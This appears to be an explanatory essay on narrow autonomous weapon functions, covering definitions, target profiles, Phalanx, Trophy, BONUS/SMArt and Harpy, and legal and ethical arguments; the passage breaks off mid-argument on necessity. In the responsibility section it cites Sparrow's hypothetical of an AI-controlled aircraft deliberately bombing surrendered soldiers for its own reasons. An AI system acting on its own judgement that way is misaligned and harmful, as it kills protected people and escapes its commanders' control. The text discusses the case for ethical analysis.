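# Bounded autonomy in weapons: how narrow autonomous functions are justified, tested and limited

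## What is a narrow autonomous weapon function?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Some are decades old and quite simple. After a crew member switches a warship's missile-defence gun to automatic mode, the gun fires when its radar detects an object closing fast on the ship. It can shoot down an incoming missile this way without anyone ordering that particular shot. A landmine doesn't even need a computer. A soldier lays and arms it, and days or years later a weight on the pressure plate sets it off.

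In both cases a person acts, and a sensor reading later triggers the weapon. The person knows roughly what kind of thing will set it off, but not which particular thing or when.

### From activation to strike

Activation is the last human act before the weapon can select and strike targets by itself. People activate the gun by switching it to automatic mode and the mine by arming it. After that, they can influence the choice of target only if they are supervising the weapon and step in.

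The weapon's sensors then measure properties such as heat, movement, shape, speed, weight and sound, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. A sensor registers a radar echo with a certain speed and heading, or a load on a plate, rather than a "missile" or a "soldier".

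The weapon then compares the measurements with a target profile, the generalised description that a sensed object must match before the weapon fires. The gun's profile combines features such as speed and direction, while the mine's may be only a minimum weight. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British organisation Article 36, proposed this concept as a building block for definitions and rules because weapons of very different physical build share the same process. A profile is always a proxy for the intended target. If designers describe missiles as fast, inbound objects, anything else that is fast and inbound will match too.

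The trigger is the sensed condition that causes the weapon to apply force. In a mine, the match is itself the trigger, but other weapons have further conditions. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over an area and dives on enemy radars, breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting. The legal scholar Aurel Sari uses this example in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) to show how people and machines share targeting. People choose the category of target, build the profile and set how close a match has to be. The machine does what Sari calls individuation, which means determining that a particular object is the one to strike at that place and time.

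### Three definitions

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) covers any weapon system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats this as the standard view among states, campaigners and scholars. A weapon still meets this description when an operator is watching and can override it. The directive also applies to non-lethal force, as the annotated text from the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) shows.

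The ICRC defines autonomous weapons similarly but describes the mechanism in more detail. Under its definition, these weapons select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the use of force based on a generalised target profile.

A third definition comes from a report that a United Nations group of governmental experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25, which Sari examines in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said before the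 adoption that this wording refers to what a system is capable of doing, whatever its designers built it for. A gun whose only purpose is to destroy missiles may therefore count as lethal. Lundgren and Wood find this far too broad, since falling debris from almost any interception can kill someone. Many states had wanted to leave out "lethal" altogether, arguing that lethality is an effect of a weapon and not a characteristic of it, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* sets out.

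None of the three definitions sets a minimum level of sophistication. The ICRC counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, and puts in the same class ships' close-in guns, the active protection systems that shoot at projectiles approaching a vehicle, and certain munitions that circle before attacking. Lundgren and Wood read the American definition as covering purely mechanical devices, including landmines. The UN wording largely follows the American. No term in the UN definition requires a computer, though one could doubt whether a pressure plate "identifies" anything, and the UN group's mandate concerns emerging technologies. The chair reads the definition as covering any system that itself determines which objects to strike within a category that people have set.

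Some governments have set a much higher bar for calling a weapon autonomous. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the word for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Neither the gun nor the mine would meet that definition. Lundgren and Wood reject such definitions because they exclude weapons that plainly belong in the debate, but they also think the standard view is too broad to be much use alone. They would keep a broad base definition and add terms that describe the particular system and its use, as "narrow" does.

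The ICRC's definition does not cover every automated function. If a pilot fires a missile at a particular tank and the missile locks on and steers itself to the tank, this does not make the missile an autonomous weapon system, because the pilot selected the target. Autonomous navigation alone does not make a weapon one either, and the definition also excludes software that only advises a human decision-maker.

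A weapon that picks its targets from a group chosen by people could apparently count as autonomous under one definition and not under another. CNAS (2021) describes a US Army missile designed to release six submunitions over a concentration of targets that operators had selected, with each submunition then finding and attacking an armoured vehicle. In the UN chair's reading, a system falls within the definition if the attackers specify a category of target, such as "tanks in this valley", but not if they have themselves identified a particular formation. The ICRC's wording has no such exception, and its list of autonomous weapons includes sensor-fused munitions, which are similar to the missile's submunitions.

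In the EJIL: Talk! article, Sari raises another difficulty with the UN text, which requires only that a weapon system's components be "operating together". In a military network, the sensor that finds a target, the software that checks it and the launcher that fires may differ from one engagement to the next, so nobody can list in advance what belongs to the weapon system. It is far easier to put limits on a gun with its own radar.

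### Five ways to be narrow

A narrow function is an autonomous function with a simple, fixed trigger and tight operating limits, meaning bounds on what the weapon may strike, where, for how long, how often and under whose supervision. States have accepted part of this list for some years. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN expert group's 2023 report calls on them to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations.

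| Dimension | Ship's missile-defence gun | Landmine |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and target profile | A fast object heading for the ship | Enough weight on the plate, whoever or whatever supplies it |
| Area | The gun's short range, which moves with the ship | One spot |
| Duration | As long as the crew leaves automatic mode on | Until something sets it off, it fails or someone clears it |
| Number of strikes | Several, up to the ammunition loaded | One |
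| Human supervision | An operator can stop it | None |

A simple trigger can still be indiscriminate. A landmine's trigger is among the simplest, but a soldier, a farmer or a cow can set it off. A narrow trigger therefore needs both a condition that a sensor can measure directly and a target profile that little besides the intended target fits. The least narrow functions require broad judgement, because their decisions depend on context, meaning or intent and cannot be reduced to a few measurable features. Deciding whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a hunter or a guard requires this kind of judgement.

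The larger the area and the longer the duration, the more can change between activation and strike. An officer can predict fairly well what will pass through a small stretch of sea in the next ten minutes, but no one can do that for a province over a month. A small area may also move with the ship, so a gun that was safe to leave on automatic in open water may no longer be safe when the ship enters a busy strait.

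The number of strikes a weapon can make limits how many times it can repeat a mistake. A weapon that has misidentified one object may misidentify the next ten in the same way before anyone notices. Counting strikes per device can mislead, because each mine strikes only once but armies lay mines by the thousand.

The degree of human supervision also varies. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons in use today, except mines, have a human operator who watches in real time and can intervene. The value of this supervision depends on what the operator can see and how much time they have to check it, which is very little when a missile is seconds away.

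A weapon can be narrow in one dimension and broad in another. The mine is as narrow as possible in area and number of strikes, but very broad in duration, profile and supervision. The ICRC describes the humanitarian results as unacceptable. The Harpy has a fairly narrow profile, a radar signal that matches a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, but its users can send it into an area without knowing where in that area any radar stands, according to the Lieber Institute article. Calling a weapon "narrow" without naming the dimension omits most of the necessary information, and narrowness in one dimension does not automatically make up for breadth in another.

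### The rules of attack

International humanitarian law, which governs how parties fight wars, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others. The main written source for the three rules that matter most here is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions.

Under the principle of distinction, the parties to a conflict must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. It is also unlawful to target soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of action.

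Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker expects civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive relative to the military advantage. There is no fixed ratio, and the answer depends on the surroundings. For example, a strike on a rocket launcher may be lawful in the desert but unlawful beside a full hospital.

Precautions in attack are the steps that planners and commanders must take before and during an attack to spare civilians. Under Article 57 of the Protocol, they must "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is not civilian, and they must choose weapons and methods with the aim of reducing civilian harm. Breeze (2023), in written evidence on AI in weapons, describes the duty to verify as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

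All three rules concern particular targets in particular places, but the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not yet know which target it will strike. The ICRC says users must satisfy themselves at activation that every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period, will be lawful. But Sari argues in the Lieber Institute article that nobody can verify an object that has not yet appeared, so the machine necessarily carries out part of the verification. Sari still accepts that tight limits on targets, time and place would make the ICRC's advance assessment realistic.

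The difficulty of the assessment depends heavily on the kind of target. A warship or an incoming missile is a military objective by nature, meaning that it is military because of what it is. A military objective by use is an ordinarily civilian object that becomes a lawful target only because of how someone is using it, such as a school with troops firing from its windows or a lorry carrying shells. Lawyers also recognise objects that become military through their location or intended purpose. A warship remains a military objective from one day to the next, and designers can put its shape and radar signature into a profile. The school may stop being a target within the hour, when the troops leave, but its walls will look the same to a sensor.

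The ICRC reports that militaries currently use autonomous weapons generally only against military objectives by nature. This removes much of the legal difficulty but not the problem of recognizing targets. Sari points out that rocket launchers are military objectives by nature, but this does not establish that an object detected by a sensor is a rocket launcher rather than an ice-cream van.

### Reliability and predictability

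Reliability is how consistently a system works as designed, while predictability is how well its users can foresee what it will do in particular circumstances. A mine that explodes every time something heavy enough presses on it is perfectly reliable, but the soldier who laid it cannot foresee whether a combatant or a child will step there years later. A gun that jams once in fifty bursts is less reliable, but a crew that knows the rate can plan for jams.

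A false engagement is a strike on something that was not a lawful or intended target. It can result from a component failure, such as a faulty sensor reporting a speed that no object had. It can also occur when every component works, if the weapon fires at an aircraft that fits the target profile but that its designers did not anticipate. More testing for component failures would not reveal the second kind of error.

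The ICRC says the risk of unintended strikes depends on how reliable the weapon is in the specific circumstances of use and how predictable its effects are, and expects the risk to grow as the surroundings become more complex. Weapons in war also face hacking, false signals, enemy deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons. A failure rate measured on a quiet test range may therefore greatly underestimate the failure rate on a battlefield.

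A simple trigger helps make a weapon reliable because it has fewer parts and less software that can fail. Limiting the weapon to a small area and a short period helps make its behaviour predictable, even when the mechanism is no better, because conditions stay close to those the user knew at activation.

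## How are limits built into weapons already in use?

Armed forces have relied on narrow autonomous functions for more than forty years. Four weapons show most of the ways designers and commanders limit these functions: a gun that defends a ship, a launcher that defends a tank, an artillery shell whose contents search for armoured vehicles, and an unmanned aircraft that dives on radars. They differ in how much is left to the people who activate the weapon and how much to the sensor that triggers it.

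### Phalanx

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun for destroying missiles and aircraft that have got past a fleet's other defences. The U.S. Navy first installed it in 1980, on the USS Coral Sea, according to the Navy's *MK 15* (2021). In automatic mode, it can, without a further order, detect a target, track it, fire at it and assess whether the target has been destroyed.

A person decides when to switch that mode on. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2017) lists three things the control system then checks about each object on its radar: whether it is coming closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun fires only at objects heading for the ship at a speed between a lower and an upper limit, both of which people can adjust by hand.

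None of these checks identifies the object. Larger missile-defence systems often send a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but SIPRI found this equipment uncommon on close-in guns. Even this equipment can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly, since one that does not answer is not necessarily hostile.

An operator can stop the gun at any time. If nobody does, it can fire for only about twenty seconds before its magazine is empty, based on the Navy's figures of 1,550 rounds and 4,500 rounds a minute.

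The Navy has widened the list of targets since 1980. A version called Block 1B, which it first installed in 1999, has an extra optical sensor and can also engage helicopters, drones and small fast boats. These are harder cases than missiles because civilians use them too. Block 1B also gives operators a better chance to check a target before the gun fires. The manufacturer's page, RTX's *Last line of defense*, describes control stations in this version where operators can identify the target by eye.

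A land version of the gun defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. SIPRI reports that this version engages only incoming projectiles, apparently because a mistake on land is more likely to hurt bystanders. According to a speaker at a meeting in Switzerland, recorded in *Expert Meeting* (ICRC, 2016), the gun avoids aircraft by using constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly planes to calculate the zones in which it may fire. Its rounds destroy themselves, which reduces the danger from those that miss. The speaker added that the gun operated only for limited times and that nobody had reported harm to bystanders in eleven years, though the record gives no data to support this claim.

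### Trophy

Trophy, from the Israeli company Rafael, protects an armoured vehicle much as Phalanx protects a ship. Israel has had it on Merkava tanks since 2011. Lappin's *Rafael announces Trophy APS upgrade to counter higher threats* describes four radar antennas around the turret that together cover every direction. The radar measures the path of an approaching projectile. A launcher fires a burst of metal at the projectile only if the computer calculates that the projectile would hit the vehicle. Calibre Defence's *IAV 2025* (2025) puts the whole sequence at less than a second.

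The crew normally has Trophy on for a whole journey and can override it or shut it down, but SIPRI's survey concludes that nobody could authorise or supervise an individual interception in the time available. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, suggests in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that designers may need to make autonomous systems work at human speed so that users can control them. An active protection system that worked at human speed would not stop a rocket, so the case for Trophy has to depend on what triggers it and on the crew's judgement about when to leave it on.

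That judgement matters because even a correct interception can hurt people. Many active protection systems use explosive rounds, and SIPRI reported in 2017 that the US military worried about the danger to civilians and friendly troops. American Abrams tanks have since received Trophy (Greenberg, 2024, *Trophy vehicle defense system gets top attack upgrade*). Israel reportedly used it in Gaza in 2014 without civilian casualties, but SIPRI cautions that little is known about the effects of such systems in combat. Public sources describe a trigger that depends only on the projectile, which leaves the crew to judge whether anyone is standing beside the tank.

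### BONUS and SMArt 155

BONUS and SMArt 155 are artillery shells that carry sensor-fuzed submunitions, small warheads that go off when their own sensors find a target. The gun crew decides where to aim and when to fire. BONUS can reach a target area up to 35 kilometres away, according to its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and SMArt 155 can reach one up to 22 kilometres away, according to General Dynamics' *155mm SMArt*.

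Each shell releases two submunitions above that area. They spin as they fall, so their sensors sweep the ground for something with the heat and outline of an armoured vehicle. A match sets off the warhead, which fires a metal slug down into the target.

Nobody can recall a submunition after its release, and its limits come mostly from the fact that it is falling. It can search only the ground beneath it until it lands, and it can strike only once. BONUS can search at most 32,000 square metres, or between four and five football pitches. If a submunition finds no target, it destroys itself. EDR Magazine's *SMArt is back!* describes two mechanisms for this in SMArt. One uses the submunition's radar to measure its height and detonates it, and the other acts as a backup when the battery powers down.

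The main difference between sensor-fuzed shells and landmines is that the shells self-destruct. Self-destruction is also one of the criteria by which the treaty against cluster munitions exempts some weapons of this kind. The sensors can't identify which side a tank belongs to, so the crew has to choose ground in advance where any armoured vehicle will be an enemy one. Armies continue to buy these shells. According to BAE Systems, Sweden's 2025 order for BONUS was its third since 2017.

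### Harpy

Harpy is a loitering munition that circles until it finds a radar. Before launch, its operators set the area and the radio frequencies that count as a target. Its seeker measures only radio emissions. According to Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), when the seeker picks up a match, Harpy homes in on the source and destroys it, with no operator immediately supervising. The catalogue gives Harpy a range of 200 kilometres and an endurance of nine hours, though SIPRI gives the nine-hour figure for a newer version, the Harpy NG. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls the weapon "fully autonomous and independent" in its brochure *HARPY* (2025).

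Harpy breaks off its attack if the target radar falls silent. Otherwise, it stops mainly when it runs out of fuel. According to SIPRI, most loitering munitions cannot be recovered, and they destroy themselves if they find no target. Operators can also program the Harpy NG to ditch in a chosen place, which ends the danger, or to attack a secondary target, which extends it. Unlike the original Harpy, the NG has a mode that keeps an operator involved.

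Germany, Britain and the United States began work on loitering munitions that could attack by themselves, but by 2017 none of those programmes had got past research and development, partly because of cost and technical problems. SIPRI also cites the controversy over autonomous targeting and reports that the US Air Force was reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

### The four weapons compared

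| Dimension | Phalanx | Trophy | BONUS and SMArt 155 | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and target profile | An object on course to hit the ship, within set speed limits | A projectile on course to hit the vehicle | The heat and outline of an armoured vehicle | A radar signal on a preset list |
| Area | The gun's short range, which moves with the ship | The vehicle's immediate surroundings, which move with it | Up to 32,000 square metres (BONUS) | A preset search area, which may be far from the launcher |
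| Duration | As long as automatic mode is on | Often a whole journey | The submunition's fall | Up to nine hours |
| Number of strikes | Several, up to 1,550 rounds | Several, with reloading | One per submunition, two per shell | One |
| Human supervision | An operator can stop it | The crew can switch it off but cannot veto a single shot | None after firing | None after launch in the original version |

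Harpy has a very narrow trigger. Few objects emit the signals of an air-defence radar, and most of those are military by nature. But Harpy searches for hours over an area its operators may not be able to see, and the signal carries no information about what surrounds the radar. Harpy would therefore treat a mobile radar the same way whether it was still in the field where it stood at launch or, as may happen, parked next to a clinic six hours later.

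Phalanx is narrowly limited in nearly every respect except the number of strikes. Its target profile is looser than Harpy's, but the crew can tolerate this because the gun covers only the space around their own ship, and they can watch that space and switch the gun off if an airliner or a friendly helicopter comes near. Harpy's users can't monitor and stop it in this way, so they rely almost entirely on the target profile and the choice of area to limit what it attacks.

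The potential harm depends on who is nearby as well as on area and duration, so a submunition that falls on a busy road could do more harm than a Harpy over an empty desert.

### What it takes to remove a limit

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a report by SIPRI and the ICRC, sorts limits by what people control: the weapon's settings, the environment around it, and how users interact with it. Another way to sort them is by what keeps them in place, which may be hardware, software, an order, or the absence of civilians. This shows how easily somebody could remove a limit.

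Physical limits, such as range, fuel and the number of warheads, are the hardest to remove. Operators cannot make Phalanx fire more rounds than it has loaded, or make a BONUS submunition strike twice. The sensor is also a physical limit. Harpy's seeker responds only to radio emissions, so new software could not make the weapon attack a lorry that transmits nothing.

To get past that limit, IAI built a different weapon, the Mini Harpy, which has a camera and an infrared sensor as well as the radar seeker. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types". Watts and Bode cite a press report that an operator guides the weapon against targets that do not transmit, so users may allow it less autonomy than the brochure advertises. But the hardware no longer prevents autonomous attacks on those targets. An army can also get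 around a physical limit, such as one strike per Harpy, by buying more of the weapons.

Software limits include zones, timers, speed limits and lists of permitted signals. They can stay fixed during an engagement and still be changed from one day to the next. People can already adjust Phalanx's speed limits by hand, and a new list of frequencies could direct Harpy at radars its makers never intended it to attack, including civilian ones.

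Trophy is an example of software widening a weapon's target set. Rafael designed it to stop conventional anti-tank projectiles. In 2024 the company announced that Trophy could also intercept drones and missiles that dive on a vehicle from above, and Greenberg reported that existing owners could get this capability through a software upgrade. A Rafael representative later told Calibre Defence that stopping drones took software upgrades and "minor changes to the hardware". In the same talk he said the company had updated hundreds of systems during the fighting in Gaza and on Israel's northern border, all with the same hardware.

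Trophy remains a defensive system after the upgrade, and there are good reasons to protect a crew from drones. But while anti-tank missiles are military by nature, the drones that concern Rafael include models "that you can buy online", which journalists and rescue workers also fly. The condition that the object must threaten the vehicle therefore has to exclude more objects than it did in 2011.

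Procedural limits govern when a commander may switch on the automatic mode, for how long, and who must watch it. A new order can remove these limits in minutes. SIPRI's 2017 survey gives the example of Aegis, an American naval combat system whose crews use the fully automatic mode only to defend their own ship against anti-ship missiles. On the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, the choice of mode determines whether a human must decide to fire. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to find and shoot people without human help. Prospective customers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and give the command to fire. The company said every customer used this mode, but the gun retained a fully autonomous one.

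Public sources don't always make clear whether a limit is built into the software or only written in the instructions. SIPRI's 2017 survey states that Trophy, when mounted on an unmanned vehicle, will shut down if it loses contact with its remote operator, citing an ICRC expert meeting. In the record of that meeting, however, the speaker said that the system "should not be used" with unreliable communications, and that an operator who let it run anyway would be accountable. Unlike an instruction, an automatic shutdown would protect bystanders even if the operator were careless. One way to enforce an instruction automatically is to add a separate monitor that overrides the weapon when it is about to breach a limit.

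Environmental limits keep civilians out of the area where the weapon is active. At sea and in the air, forces declare exclusion zones and warn ships and aircraft by radio; on land they put up fences and signs. These measures can fail without anyone deciding to remove them, because people come back to their fields, fences fall down and ships sail into busier waters. Armies fenced and marked minefields for decades, but according to SIPRI's 2020 report, this did not effectively reduce the risk to civilians. The report also emphasizes that users still have a duty to judge each attack in a cleared area, and notes that exclusion is likely to be difficult in towns.

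A weapon that is narrow today may therefore not stay narrow. Most of BONUS's limits come from gravity and its single warhead, so an army could loosen them only by ordering a different shell. Phalanx is much better supervised, but many of its limits are settings or standing orders. A captain could make it much less narrow without changing any parts, by leaving the automatic mode on all day with wider speed limits and nobody at the console.

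### Current practice

The ICRC reported in a 2025 paper that militaries generally aim autonomous weapons only at objects that are military by nature, and that a person supervises almost all of these weapons other than mines in real time. According to the paper, militaries use most of them only where there are no civilians or where barriers or other measures keep civilians out, and many are fixed in place.

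The ICRC gives no counts, so "majority" and "almost all" are hard to check, but SIPRI's older figures are broadly consistent with them. In 2017 SIPRI found automatic air-defence systems in the arsenals of at least 89 countries, but only four loitering munitions in service that could find and attack targets entirely by themselves after launch, all of them Israeli. Supervised defensive weapons were clearly the norm, but neither an original Harpy nor a falling BONUS submunition has a supervisor, and Trophy's crew can supervise the system but not its shots. The ICRC itself does not regard current practice as enough, because it finds that these conditions of use do not work equally well everywhere and leave some humanitarian, ethical and legal concerns unanswered.

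Human supervision is also weaker than it sounds. SIPRI's 2020 report explains that people supervise automatic systems poorly because their attention drifts. They stop checking a system that usually works, and they override one that has given false alarms, even when it is right. When an emergency follows hours of quiet, they may not understand the situation in time. This problem contributed to the Patriot air-defence system's attacks on friendly forces in Iraq in 2003.

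SIPRI's remedies include training, displays that keep the operator mentally involved, and enough staff. For the last of these it cites a rule that the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke proposed for unmanned vehicles:

people needed = vehicles + payloads on those vehicles + 1 safety officer

One vehicle with one payload needs three people under this rule, and ten such vehicles need twenty-one.

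The ICRC names four trends in military interest and investment that risk eroding the existing limits. Armed forces are rapidly bringing AI into targeting, developing swarms in which many weapons act together, and giving weapons more autonomy generally. They are also broadening the types of target and the situations of use, including with offensive weapons such as loitering munitions. The ICRC cites these trends in arguing for a new treaty, so it has a reason to stress them, but the weapons described above support at least its claim that the types of target are broadening. Phalanx can now also target boats and helicopters, Trophy can target drones, and the Mini Harpy can target objects that emit no signal.

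Swarms would be particularly hard to supervise. By Murphy and Burke's rule, a swarm of fifty armed drones with one payload each would need 101 people, but much of the appeal of a swarm is that a few operators can direct it as a whole. Militaries would have to give up either the small crew or the close supervision that the rule is meant to provide.

The catalogue by Watts and Bode shows the shift towards offensive weapons. Of its 24 loitering munitions, only three are anti-radar weapons like Harpy. Eight are for use against armour and thirteen against people, the kind of target for which a fixed profile is least suitable. The catalogue is a sample of what companies offer, based mostly on their brochures and press reports. Operators control many of these weapons remotely, and Watts and Bode stress that they cannot know whether armed forces have used the autonomous features.

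## Why might narrow limits make autonomous force easier to justify?

Four arguments support the idea that narrow limits make autonomous force easier to justify. They concern what a user can foresee, how stable a target's legal status is, who is responsible for a strike, and whether a person could have responded in time. All four help justify a gun that shoots down missiles, but only some help justify a munition that spends hours searching for radars to attack.

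### Foresight

The ICRC's legal case for limits has roughly this form:

1. A person who activates an autonomous weapon must make sure that every strike it may go on to make will be lawful.
2. Nobody can judge all those strikes at activation unless the possible outcomes are few.
3. The outcomes are few only if strict limits apply to the targets, area, duration and number of strikes.
4. Therefore, people can lawfully activate an autonomous weapon only within strict limits.

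The first premise depends on when an attack begins, which lawyers disagree about. If an attack began only when the weapon selected an object, nobody would be assessing the attack when it started. The ICRC therefore treats each engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins at activation. It cites a 1996 treaty protocol on mines, under which several rules of attack apply once soldiers lay the mine.

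The ICRC expects users to account only for relevant changes that they could reasonably foresee, so "every strike" does not require a crew to rule out every accident, which no crew could do. A crew may have an excuse for hitting an aircraft where none had any reason to fly, but not for hitting an airliner after leaving its gun on automatic near an airport.

Arithmetic supports the second premise. If a weapon might meet three kinds of object in two kinds of surroundings, its user has six combinations to consider, which is manageable. If it might meet twenty kinds of object in fifty places, and traffic and crowds change with each of the twenty-four hours of the day, there are 24,000. No officer will examine these one by one, and a general impression that most of them would be lawful is not enough, because the duty covers them all.

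A time limit also makes proportionality easier to judge, because military advantage changes as quickly as the danger to civilians. Destroying a radar on the morning of an air raid may open a path for the aircraft, while destroying an identical one the next day may achieve little. In the ICRC's view, an attacker may judge strikes on several radars in light of the whole raid if they belong to one concerted attack, but must otherwise justify each strike separately. A weapon still searching after the raid could therefore hit the right kind of object when the advantage no longer justifies the danger to civilians nearby.

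One possible objection is that foreseeing a type of strike is not the same as choosing a particular one. An officer who expects the weapon to hit some tank in a valley has made no judgement about the tank it actually hits. A comparison in *Robots and Respect*, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, weakens this objection. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates probably doesn't know whom it will kill either, and current thinking about the ethics of war has not rejected such weapons. Sparrow adds that many people are uneasy about anonymous long-range killing too.

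The comparison is only partly fair, since the missile officer still chooses the place and time. How much is lost by deciding about a whole type of target at once depends on the type. A ship's crew would lose little, because they would have no reason to shoot down one incoming missile and spare another. Deciding about all lorries at once would lose a great deal, because some may be carrying shells and others families.

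### Stable status

This difference between missiles and lorries is the basis of a second argument:

1. A military objective by nature usually remains one between activation and strike.
2. A user who restricts a weapon to such objects can therefore settle the legal status of its targets at activation.
3. The weapon then has only to recognise the object, and need not judge what anyone is using it for.
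4. Therefore, autonomous force is easier to justify against these objects than against objects that are military by use.

The ICRC compares a weapon that reacts to the sonar signature, shape and direction of an enemy submarine with one that reacts to utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to set off the anti-submarine weapon, but civilians fleeing in similar trucks could easily set off the other one.

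The argument also depends on sensors being able to recognise the targets, which they may not be able to do even when a target's military status never changes. An air force transport plane built to an airliner's design is military on every flight, but a radar may not be able to tell it from the airliner.

A military object's status as a legitimate target is less stable than it looks. Sparrow describes a warship that is no longer a military threat because its guns no longer work, or because it has a hole below the waterline and the whole crew is busy keeping it afloat. Its radar and infrared profile may nonetheless be unchanged. He also mentions foreign warships passing through another state's waters with permission, neutral troops stationed near lawful targets, and old tanks that children climb on in playgrounds. Attacking any of these would be wrong, even though all are military in type.

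The ICRC concludes only that restricting weapons to military objectives by nature lowers the risk of hitting something civilian. Under Additional Protocol I, destroying an object must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and the object's nature alone cannot establish that.

Defenders of narrow weapons can answer many of these cases with limits on place and time. A weapon used at sea won't encounter a playground, and there are few civilian submarines. Sparrow accepts that sensors can distinguish military from civilian objects fairly easily in anti-submarine warfare, air combat, and attacks on artillery or air defences. If a commander confines the weapon to a well-defined area where victory matters enough, he thinks it might be possible to guarantee that destroying any military object there would be justified. He concludes that autonomous weapons are not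 inherently indiscriminate. But the crippled warship remains a problem, because it may be inside the area and still match the weapon's target profile.

Unlike a warship, a missile in flight has no crew who might surrender, and once it has turned away from the ship Phalanx is defending, it no longer meets the system's conditions for firing. The stable-status argument therefore works much better for missiles than for warships, though people often give both as examples of the same kind of safe target.

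### Responsibility

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that knowingly bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The bombing is not a targeting error, and the system has reasons for it, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a person had done this, it would be a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be held responsible.

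Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility when an autonomous weapon kills: the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine itself. The programmers may have warned the buyers of the risk, and they could neither predict nor control the choices of a system that learns from experience. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer did not choose the target, and the more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer. Punishing the machine would achieve nothing unless it could suffer, and Sparrow doubts that machines ever will. Yet he holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and that killing people when nobody can answer for it treats them "like vermin". Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap.

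Narrow functions suggest a reply:

1. A person is responsible for a strike that carries out a decision he or she made.
2. A weapon with a fixed trigger and tight operating limits adds no decision of its own.
3. A strike within those limits therefore carries out the decision of the person who activated the weapon.
4. Therefore, that person is responsible, and there is no gap.

Sparrow agrees with most of this. He places the gap between things with little or no autonomy, for which the person who put them in place is responsible, and full moral agents, who are responsible for themselves. Child soldiers fall into this gap because they make real choices but cannot bear full blame for them, and Sparrow expects future robots to fall into it too. He regards the "fire and forget" weapons of 2007 as ethically no different from other modern long-range weapons. In *Robots and Respect*, he likewise calls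 Phalanx "automatic" and reserves "autonomous" for systems complex enough to leave some uncertainty about what they will attack, even when they work perfectly. His argument therefore does not cover narrow weapons, so they are not counterexamples to it.

However, a fixed trigger is not sufficient. Anti-personnel mines have some of the simplest triggers, yet Sparrow says that nobody takes responsibility for the decision about who is killed. Someone who lays a mine has decided that whoever steps there will be hurt, which is hardly a decision about any particular person. The first premise works only if the earlier decision was specific enough, which requires that the person could foresee what the weapon would strike. The responsibility argument therefore fails wherever the foresight argument fails.

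Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a way to make such advance decisions specific. Commanders would write an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients set out what doctors may do to them once they can no longer decide for themselves. They would write it after working with the weapon in training, trials and simulation. For very fast systems, the simulation would run slowly enough for people to work through each decision. Devitt leaves the legal and ethical requirements for later work, and the medical model is imperfect because patients make decisions about their own bodies, while commanders authorise harm to others. But the proposal shows what a "human decision already made" could consist of. The directive might be short for a gun that fires only at incoming missiles, but for a weapon that had to interpret people's behaviour,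 commanders would have to anticipate an enormous range of situations.

Some defenders of autonomous weapons deny that any such weapon, narrow or broad, creates a responsibility gap. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Michael Robillard argues that it is incoherent to say a machine makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, argues that such machines get their goals from people, so they can malfunction but cannot commit war crimes. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (2016), Simpson and Müller defend the weapons within just war theory and reject the idea that responsibility is the crucial moral question. If any of these views is right, narrow weapons have no advantage over broad ones on responsibility, because both are equally free of the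 problem.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins describe Robillard as tracing responsibility to the designers, since the weapon only carries out conditional orders that they programmed. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins reply that soldiers have a moral relationship with the people who use weapons against them, not with the people who design them. Otherwise, an elderly engineer could be a legitimate target because of an aircraft he worked on thirty years ago. There is much less need to trace responsibility to the designers of a narrow weapon, because the person who activates it can know the conditions under which it will fire.

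### Necessity

Trophy has to fire before anyone could authorise the shot, which suggests an argument from self-defence:

1. Some attacks arrive faster than a person can identify them and respond.
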